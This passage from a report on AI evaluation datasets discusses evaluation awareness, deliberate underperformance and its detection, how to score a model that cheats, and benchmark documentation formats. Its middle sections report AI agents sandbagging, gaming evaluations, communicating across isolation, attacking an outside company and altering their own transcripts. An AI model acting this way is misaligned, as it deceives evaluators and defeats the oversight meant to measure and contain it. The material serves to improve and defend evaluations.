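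QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it never mentioned a test. The absence of the written remarks explained only 4 to 10 per cent of this fall in refusals. About half arose because the same units also contribute directly to refusal, so suppressing them would reduce refusals whether or not the model recognised a test. Unstated awareness might explain the remainder, perhaps two-fifths of the fall. Earlier experiments that suppressed awareness and saw safety decline probably overstated the link between the two because they included this direct effect on refusal.

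The direction of the effect also varies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B's compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that presenting harmful requests as hypothetical roughly doubled the signs of awareness, yet models switched from refusal to compliance about twice as often as the other way. An evaluator therefore can't correct a safety score by assuming that awareness always raises it.

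Unstated awareness is harder to study because the transcript contains no sign of it. In the six models that Heidari and colleagues tested, an internal signal separated test prompts from ordinary ones, but its correlation with stated awareness never exceeded 0.19. The models stated awareness so rarely that a low correlation was likely, but the result still means that evaluators can't treat silence as evidence that a model mistook a test for real use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it tested in scenarios where an AI agent could act against its operator. It warns that monitoring only outputs will miss a model that acts on awareness without stating it.

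These experiments require access to a model's internal activity, so most of them used open models. The size of the effect in the strongest closed models is much less certain.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging matters most when a high score has unwelcome consequences, such as a delay to a model's release. A developer could train a model to hide an ability, or a model could learn to do so by itself.

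Psychologists can detect the crudest cases of faked memory loss by checking whether a person scores below chance on a multiple-choice test. Someone who knows nothing should get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, and has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting all of 16 such questions wrong. A score of zero therefore suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. More questions make this check more powerful. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models prompted to underperform don't fail in this way. They tend to favour one answer position instead, which gives a score near chance if the correct answers are evenly distributed across positions.

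Shuffling the order of the answers can expose this habit, because a model that picks the third option on most questions, whatever it contains, is not trying to answer them. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) used this method, but notes that a more capable model could in principle imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one. A model that could score 80 per cent but deliberately scores a plausible 50 in this way would pass both checks, and testing it on ten times as many items would not expose it.

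*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators can find such models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one task. To show that they still had the ability, those two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on that task when the prompt contained a secret password. The other three could have odd habits, such as switching languages, as long as these didn't affect their scores. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

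In the first phase, the evaluators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. This helped them find the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, while random guessing would average 2.5.

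Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. A single worked example from the same evaluation restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, perhaps because they had misunderstood the task. An evaluator who sees a score rise from 55 to 70 per cent after one example therefore can't tell whether the model had been sandbagging. This may not matter for judging dangerous abilities, since the higher score is the relevant one in both cases.

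Worked examples from other tasks did not help, so a dataset's builder would need to set aside examples of each kind of task and leave them out of the final score. Evaluators would also need permission to train the model. The study may make the remedy look too reliable. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model with a password may be easier to expose than one that underperforms for reasons of its own. But a model that reasons about its strategy in writing may be easier to catch than the study's models, which had learned the behaviour directly. The study involved only ten models, including those from a trial round, and one team of evaluators, so it can't provide a general detection rate.

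### How to score a cheat

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating on its standard setup than with any other public model it had tested. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating.

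| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the first figure as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's. The third figure would put Sol far ahead of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had measured at 16 hours or more. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set are meant to take 16 hours or longer, so a few cheats on long tasks can change the estimate a lot.

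Each rule for scoring cheats assumes something about how the model would have done without cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 30 are cheats. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheats count as failures, 57 per cent if the evaluator discards them, and 70 per cent if they count as successes. If the model had been unable to cheat, it would have succeeded on between none and all of those 30 attempts, so its honest success rate lies between 40 and 70 per cent. Running 10,000 attempts with the same proportions would not narrow that range.

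Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated is neutral only if, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. That is probably not the case, because models have more reason to cheat on tasks they can't solve. In METR's case, discarding these attempts also left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

How to score cheating depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. A company that wants to know how often an agent will finish a job by permitted means should count cheating as failure. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities also needs to consider the upper figure, which counts cheating as success, because a model that cheats on a task may have been able to solve it, and because the ability to find weaknesses in an environment can itself do harm.

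All of this has to be settled before the test. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would be exempt under the first rule and covered under the other two. A developer who saw the results before choosing a rule could use the low figure for the safety policy and the high one for its advertising. An acceptance criterion should define cheating and specify who looks for it, how they look, and how attempts that involve it are counted. It could also set a limit on cheating, such as 10 per cent of attempts, above which the evaluator reports a range or no result.

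The definition of cheating is harder to settle than the arithmetic. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions don't rule out a shortcut, one evaluator may call it cheating and another a clever solution.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion that mattered for safety therefore did not come from METR's own dataset and depended partly on the developer's figures. OpenAI also had to approve the report. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

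METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, and says it might worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour. Detected cheating can fall because a model cheats less or because it hides the cheating better. If two models each cheat on 30 attempts, and reviewers catch 27 cheats by the first and 10 by the second, the second appears to cheat less. Its 20 undetected cheats will also count as successes, even under METR's strict rule.

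### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

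METR concluded that the agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their messages and reasoning show that they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained each code in the intended way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The expectation still shaped the agents' behaviour, so a test's builder can't assume that agents will attack only the parts that affect the score.

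Faulty items also contributed. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that the benchmark's builders had unintentionally made impossible to complete as specified. An impossible item in an ordinary dataset lowers every score a little, but here such items gave hundreds of persistent agents a reason to look for another way to pass. Auditing items is therefore a safety measure as well as a way to improve accuracy.

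The agents also researched how to alter their own transcripts. METR found small alterations in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The share is modest, but evaluators use transcripts to find cheating, and they can't find it there if it has been edited out.

METR's investigation had limits. It had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, although it says these agents are often unreliable. Its data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says where it thinks the removals mattered.

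### What the US agencies ask of test environments

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling what they call control incidents. According to the National Law Review, these are incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator has set. Cases where an outsider manipulates the agent into doing so don't count. The practices are aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

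Several of the practices concern the test environment. Operators should give agents access only to what the task requires, use each environment only once where possible, and allow network connections only to approved destinations through a monitored gateway. Operators should also expect agents to find misconfigurations often. Agents must not be able to reach the monitoring systems or the logs, and the logs should be time-stamped and tamper-resistant. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should test these controls before relying on them, work with independent outside auditors, and start or resume a run only if senior leaders accept the risk.

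After an incident, the agencies want operators to shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and keep the evidence. People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the family under investigation should cross-check them. Before restarting, operators should confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company objects that the practices are written for laboratories, although by his count about half of the incidents disclosed since July reached an outside party. He has a commercial interest, but his advice to keep independent records also applies to evaluators. The computer an agent contacts keeps its own log, which the agent may be unable to change.

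The ten practices cover containing agents rather than scoring them, so an operator could follow them all and still have no rule for handling scores from a run in which the controls failed.

### What a standard for datasets could require

Evaluators could fill that gap with a few requirements, starting with transcript review. Agents produce thousands of long records, too many to read in full, so a standard could require reviewers to read every success on the items that most affect the result, such as METR's five longest tasks, and a random sample of the remaining records. The records should come from a system that the agent can't access. Builders could also include a few tasks they know are impossible, since any success on one would reveal cheating or a faulty scorer. Given the Hugging Face attack, evaluators should run these tasks only in a well-sealed environment.

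*Realism checks* would show how easily models can tell a dataset from real use. The software that Li and colleagues released can run these checks on many existing evaluations. A strict pass mark would be premature, because the three newest models they tested easily identified transcripts from many current benchmarks as tests. Requiring builders to publish the results would be more practical. Builders who want to improve their results should probably start with the task itself, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was.

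Evaluators can also use *varied test conditions*, giving a model the same requests in benchmark format and as ordinary messages, or with the answers in a different order. A large difference in scores suggests that the result depends on how the test looks. This method needs a control, as rewritten test items do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also applied its change of framing to harmless prompts and found almost no difference, which makes it more likely that the effect on harmful prompts was real. However, if the results agree across conditions, the model may have recognised every version as a test.

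*Isolation* means keeping the reference answers and the scorer on a separate system, and keeping agents apart unless the task requires them to cooperate. SWE-Lancer fails this requirement because agents could overwrite its tests. Isolation can conflict with realism, since a sealed environment without an internet connection doesn't look much like an office. Telling a model that it is in a simulation can be worse, because a model that acts more recklessly as a result can do real damage if the environment isn't sealed. The TechRadar article describes tests in which Anthropic's models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the machines connected to the internet.

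None of these measures can prove that a model behaved normally, so a standard should also require evaluators to *state what they could not rule out*. For a safety test, an evaluator might report that the model mentioned being tested in 12 per cent of runs, that its refusal rate was the same in the other runs, and that nobody examined its internal activity. For a capability test, an evaluator might report that it had no permission to train the model and so couldn't use training to check for sandbagging. The standard should also let an evaluator report that a test produced no valid result. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

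## Documentation of datasets and results

Readers need to be able to find a statement of what a test could not rule out, along with the other information needed to interpret the score. Benchmark papers and developers' reports often leave this information out. Several groups have measured how often, and others have designed standard forms for recording the information.

### What benchmark papers report

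Bean and colleagues began their review of 445 benchmarks with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts checked those and kept 445. For each paper, one expert then answered a set of questions.

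| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

These shares are approximate. Experts reviewed 46 of the papers twice, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

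Nearly half of the definitions covered contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Bean and colleagues recorded how authors chose their items, but not how many justified the choice. Only 7 per cent of benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling. The usual standard error is calculated as if the items were drawn at random, so for most benchmarks even a reported standard error would not fully describe the uncertainty about performance on other items.

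Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure only that phenomenon.
3. Choose representative items.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Compare models with statistical methods.
7. Analyse the models' errors.
8. Justify the claim of construct validity.

Each recommendation has a checklist, which authors should publish with an explanation for any item they skipped. Bean and colleagues applied the recommendations to GSM8K and judged it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They noted that its builders had done no error analysis, and recommended adding a marker string and a held-out set.

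### What each format records

The oldest of the main documentation formats describe data. Datasheets for Datasets (Gebru et al., 2021) is a questionnaire about where a dataset came from, what it contains and how people should use it. Croissant (2024) is a metadata format that makes datasets easier to find and use. Neither was designed to explain how to score a model's answers.

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a documentation card for benchmarks that includes scoring and limitations. Writing such cards by hand is slow, so *Auto-Benchmark Card* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to draft and check them. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the evaluation method, including who or what judges the answers.

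Other formats cover results. *Every Eval Ever*, by Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), defines a standard file for each evaluation run. *EVALUATION CARDS*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), combines these files with benchmark cards and facts about the models. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists what a developer's report on a new model should disclose about tests of chemical and biological abilities.

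| Format | Contents | How people fill it in | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets (2021) | Origin, composition and uses of the data | By hand | Bordes and colleagues adapted its approach |
| Croissant (2024) | Dataset metadata | As structured metadata | Batzner and colleagues modelled their design process on it |
| BenchmarkCards (October 2024) | 30 fields on purpose, data, scoring, risks, ethics and law | By hand, or from a language model's draft | 100 draft cards; interviews with 10 users and responses from 25 benchmark authors |
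| STREAM (August 2025) | 28 criteria in six categories | By hand, with a three-page template | A comparison with three model reports |
| Auto-BenchmarkCard (December 2025) | The BenchmarkCards fields | Automatically, with optional human correction | Reuel and colleagues matched its cards to 211 benchmarks |
| Eval Factsheets (December 2025) | 27 questions in five sections | By hand, with a web form | Three worked examples |
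| Every Eval Ever (June 2026) | Source, model, settings and scores, with optional results for each item | With converters for three common testing programs and other sources | More than 200,000 results by May 2026 |
| Evaluation Cards (June 2026) | Benchmark, run and model information | Mostly automatically, from Auto-BenchmarkCard, Every Eval Ever and model catalogues | About 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks |

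A record of how an evaluation was run can explain score differences that a benchmark card can't. Batzner and colleagues cite two scores for LLaMA 65B on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the evaluators used different testing programs. Every Eval Ever keeps both as valid results and records how each was obtained. Nobody can alter a record once the repository has accepted it, so maintainers handle mistakes through explicit corrections and retractions.

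### How complete and accurate the records are

A standard reporting form doesn't help if most of its fields are blank. Batzner and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the results in their repository did not include the platform that ran the model. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23 per cent of results included the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

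Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' records contained none of the settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6 per cent of them on average.

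The same audit found that the median benchmark had only 3 of its 28 documentation fields (10.7 per cent) filled in. This is better evidence of how little information exists in a standard form than of how little the benchmarks' authors documented. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card, so many fields were probably blank because nobody had yet converted the original paper into a card. Likewise, a temperature setting given in a paper's appendix may never have been entered in the database.

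Checking the original reports avoids this problem. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to assess reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. For most evaluations, two analysts made separate judgements, then settled disagreements with the third author's help. The companies could object before the assessment was final.

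Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but individual evaluations met fewer. The best-documented evaluation in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question, full details of how the evaluators tried to get the best performance from the model, or a description of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

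Reed and colleagues also show how a missing detail can hide progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version recommended by the test's developer, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have mentioned it, but someone who read only that report might conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

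Adding information can also mislead. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's chart, Gemini appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests. But according to a note under the chart, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. A record should therefore give the test version for both the human baseline and the model.

Automatically generated cards also contain errors. Sokol and colleagues had GPT-4o mini draft 100 cards from benchmark papers and asked the benchmarks' authors to check them. Only 10 of the 25 authors who replied said that everything was correct or needed only minor clarification, so the paper's statement that authors "largely confirmed" the cards' accuracy is generous. Corrections concerned dataset sizes, web links, the source of the data, and whether people or models had labelled it. The authors who did not reply might have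 found more or fewer errors.

Hofmann and colleagues added a checking stage. Their system breaks a draft into short statements, retrieves relevant source passages and scores how well they support each statement. It then rewrites weakly supported parts or sends them to a person. Hofmann and colleagues don't report an error rate for the finished cards, and they point out that the check can't detect omissions. If a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions about Portuguese, a card that lists only Portuguese could pass.

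Documentation that leaves out part of a formula can change a result. The example card for BBQ, a social bias benchmark, defines the bias score as the percentage of answers other than "unknown" that match a stereotype. For questions with enough context, BBQ's own formula doubles that proportion and subtracts 1, so a model with no preference scores 0. A laboratory following the card would give the same model a score of 50 per cent.

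Writing cards by hand doesn't prevent mistakes either. The example Eval Factsheet for MT-Bench describes a test of 80 questions but also calls it a "continuous arena" with a leaderboard updated weekly. The second description seems to belong to Chatbot Arena, which the factsheet lists separately as a similar benchmark.

### A record for one dataset

A second laboratory trying to repeat a result needs different parts of the record than a decision-maker judging whether to rely on it. The following record is for an invented dataset, DoseCheck, and one result on it.

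| Field | Entry | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Finding dosing errors in adults' written prescriptions; excludes drug interactions | Decision-maker |
| Intended decision | Whether a hospital may try the system as a second check alongside a pharmacist | Decision-maker |
| Item sources | 500 random prescriptions from four hospitals' 2025 records; pharmacists added one error to each of 250 | Both |
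| Reviewers | Two pharmacists per item, working separately; a third settled disagreements | Decision-maker |
| Agreement | Same verdict on 470 of 500 items (94%); kappa 0.88 | Decision-maker |
| Known errors | 3 wrong reference answers in a random audit of 100 items, now corrected; other 400 not audited | Both |
| Contamination status | Items never published; developer's server has received them under a no-retention agreement | Both |
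| Grader version | Program 2.3; agreed with pharmacists on 198 of 200 sample responses | Both |
| Run settings | Exact model version, date, prompt file and software version; temperature 0; 2,000-token limit; no tools; one attempt | Second laboratory |
| Uncertainty | Found 225 of 250 errors (90%, 95% interval 86 to 93); wrongly flagged 20 of 250 sound prescriptions (8%, interval 5 to 12) | Both |
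| Version history | 1.0, January 2026; 1.1, April 2026, with 3 corrected answers and all earlier results regraded | Both |
| Withdrawal rule | Withdraw if items leak, or if the best system's failures no longer outnumber the estimated faulty items; review by April 2027 | Decision-maker |

The second laboratory also needs the items, the grading program and access to the same version of the model. No record can replace these. If the laboratory gets a different score, the version history and run settings are the first places to look for a reason.

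The decision-maker can ignore the token limit but needs to know where the items came from. Half of DoseCheck's prescriptions contain an error, far more than a hospital would expect. If 2 per cent of the hospital's prescriptions contain an error, the system will correctly flag about 180 in every 10,000 and wrongly flag about 784. Fewer than one in five alerts would be correct, which a pharmacist may find too few to be useful.

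Applying the withdrawal rule also requires the known errors. If 3 per cent of the 400 unaudited answers are wrong, about 12 faulty items remain. The system failed on 45 items, more than the faulty items can explain, so the dataset can still measure improvement.

The existing formats cover these fields unevenly. BenchmarkCards has no separate field for contamination, version history or withdrawal. STREAM covers agreement between graders and uncertainty, but its checklist has no item on contamination. Evaluation Cards has a field for whether a benchmark is still maintained, but that field was empty for every benchmark in the audit.

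### Publishing results item by item

NIST's AI 800-2 draft already advises evaluators to share details and data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want them to publish each item with every model's response and score, because an average can't show which items are faulty. One of their checks compares success on an item with success on the rest of the benchmark:

$$r_i = \mathrm{corr}\Big(x_{mi},\ \sum_{j\neq i}x_{mj}\Big),$$

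where $x_{mi}$ is the score of model $m$ on item $i$, and the correlation is across models. Strong models usually do better than weak ones on a sound item, so $r_i$ is positive. If the reference answer is wrong, strong models may fail while some weak ones match it by luck, which makes $r_i$ negative.

Jiang and colleagues calculated this for 567 MMLU items, using 66 models. One item had a value of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative. MMLU-Pro, a revised version reviewed by experts, had far fewer items with such low values, but still had some. A low value is a reason to inspect an item, not proof that it is faulty. With 66 independent models, the margin of error around zero is about 0.25, and an item that nearly every model solves can't separate them even if it is sound.

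Item data can also reveal a fault that affects a whole dataset. One task in bAbI tests basic deduction. For example, a model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asked what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped items that models tended to get right or wrong together, and the groups largely corresponded to which animal was the correct answer. Some models may therefore have been favouring particular animals instead of reasoning from the text.

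Saved responses can help explain why a repeated test gives a different score. Batzner and colleagues repeated tests of three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results item by item. On one benchmark, the official and repeated runs used different items because the data had been reordered, which changed the selection. On another, the official records contained empty answers from the model Pythia, all scored as zero, while the new run produced text and a few correct answers. The official zeros seem to have come from a technical fault rather than the model being unable to do the task.

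Sharing results also saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating only the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Jiang and colleagues have started another repository, OpenEval, with more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over 8 million scored responses.

Publishing test items helps developers train on them. Jiang and colleagues counter that secrecy gives the owners of private data an advantage, and that open items help more researchers detect contamination. Their argument is good for benchmarks that are already public but much weaker for held-out tests, since detecting contamination doesn't restore a test's value once its items have leaked.

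Publication can also be dangerous. A question about a pathogen may reveal which step a weapon-maker should study, and a model's correct answer may be more useful to an attacker than the question. In that case, withholding the questions but publishing the answers would do little to reduce the risk.

### Tiered disclosure

The usual reply is to give different readers different amounts of detail. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave sensitive details out of a public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues, in scoring the three model reports, counted a detail withheld for security reasons as reported if there was such a statement.

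They also suggest publishing one example item, with dangerous details removed if necessary. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested planning or recall of facts. One example would have helped while revealing little of the test. People interviewed about BenchmarkCards also wanted examples, but the card has no field for them.

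A custodian could extend this approach to item-level data:

| Reader | What the custodian releases |
|---|---|
| Public | The completed record, overall results and a safe example item |
| Approved researchers | Scores for each item and model, with code numbers instead of text |
| Auditors in a secure setting | Items, reference answers and full responses |

The middle tier is enough to calculate $r_i$, estimate an item's difficulty and recalculate scores after removing an item. Only auditors could read a suspicious item and find out what was wrong with it.

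Item scores can reveal correct answers to a developer even when they are released without the text of the items. If the model ran on the developer's own servers and the developer kept its answers, a list of right and wrong marks in a known order would show which answers were correct. The developer could use these as a partial answer key for training the next version. To prevent this, a custodian could withhold item scores from developers until it retires the items, or run the model on its own computers.

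The third party's statement should describe what the reviewers did and found, for example that two biologists checked 50 random items, found two wrong answers and regraded 100 responses. A reader can't tell from "We have reviewed the evaluation" whether anyone opened the dataset. The statement should also identify who chose and paid the reviewers. A contract can stop an evaluator from sharing items with outside auditors, as happened with FrontierMath, so custodians need to secure the right to share them before they accept the data.

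### Whether documentation improves a dataset

A complete and accurate card can describe a bad dataset. STREAM, for example, states that it assesses the quality of reporting, not of the underlying evaluation. None of the research on these formats compares the quality of datasets documented with and without them.

The user studies provide weaker evidence. The ten people interviewed about BenchmarkCards, six of them doctoral students, mostly thought the cards would help them choose and understand benchmarks. But Sokol and colleagues didn't test whether the interviewees made better choices with a card than without one. Policy specialists also liked Evaluation Cards, and one said it would save a lot of time, but its developers have not yet done a systematic usability study.

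Documentation can also become a routine that changes nothing. Hofmann and colleagues cite a study in which only 14 per cent of model cards mentioned risks, and 96 per cent of those mentions were identical. Language models make it easy to fill in blank fields, which may produce more text of this kind while making the records look complete.

The case for expecting improvement is stronger when documentation gives other people something to check. Researchers found the empty Pythia answers because they could compare saved responses. The audits described earlier led to corrections in FrontierMath and CVE-Bench because reviewers could identify specific faults and the builders could fix them.

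Timing probably matters as well. Bean and colleagues recommend using their checklist early in the design, when builders can still change how they choose items. After release, builders can only admit that they used whatever data was convenient. Documentation fields are most likely to improve a dataset when builders can't complete them honestly without doing some work. For example, builders must audit 100 answers before they can report that 3 were wrong, but they can write that results may not generalise without checking anything.

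A funder could test this by requiring a randomly chosen half of the teams building new datasets to complete a record like DoseCheck's before they write any items. Auditors who didn't know which teams had done so could then examine 100 random items from each dataset and compare the two groups' error rates.
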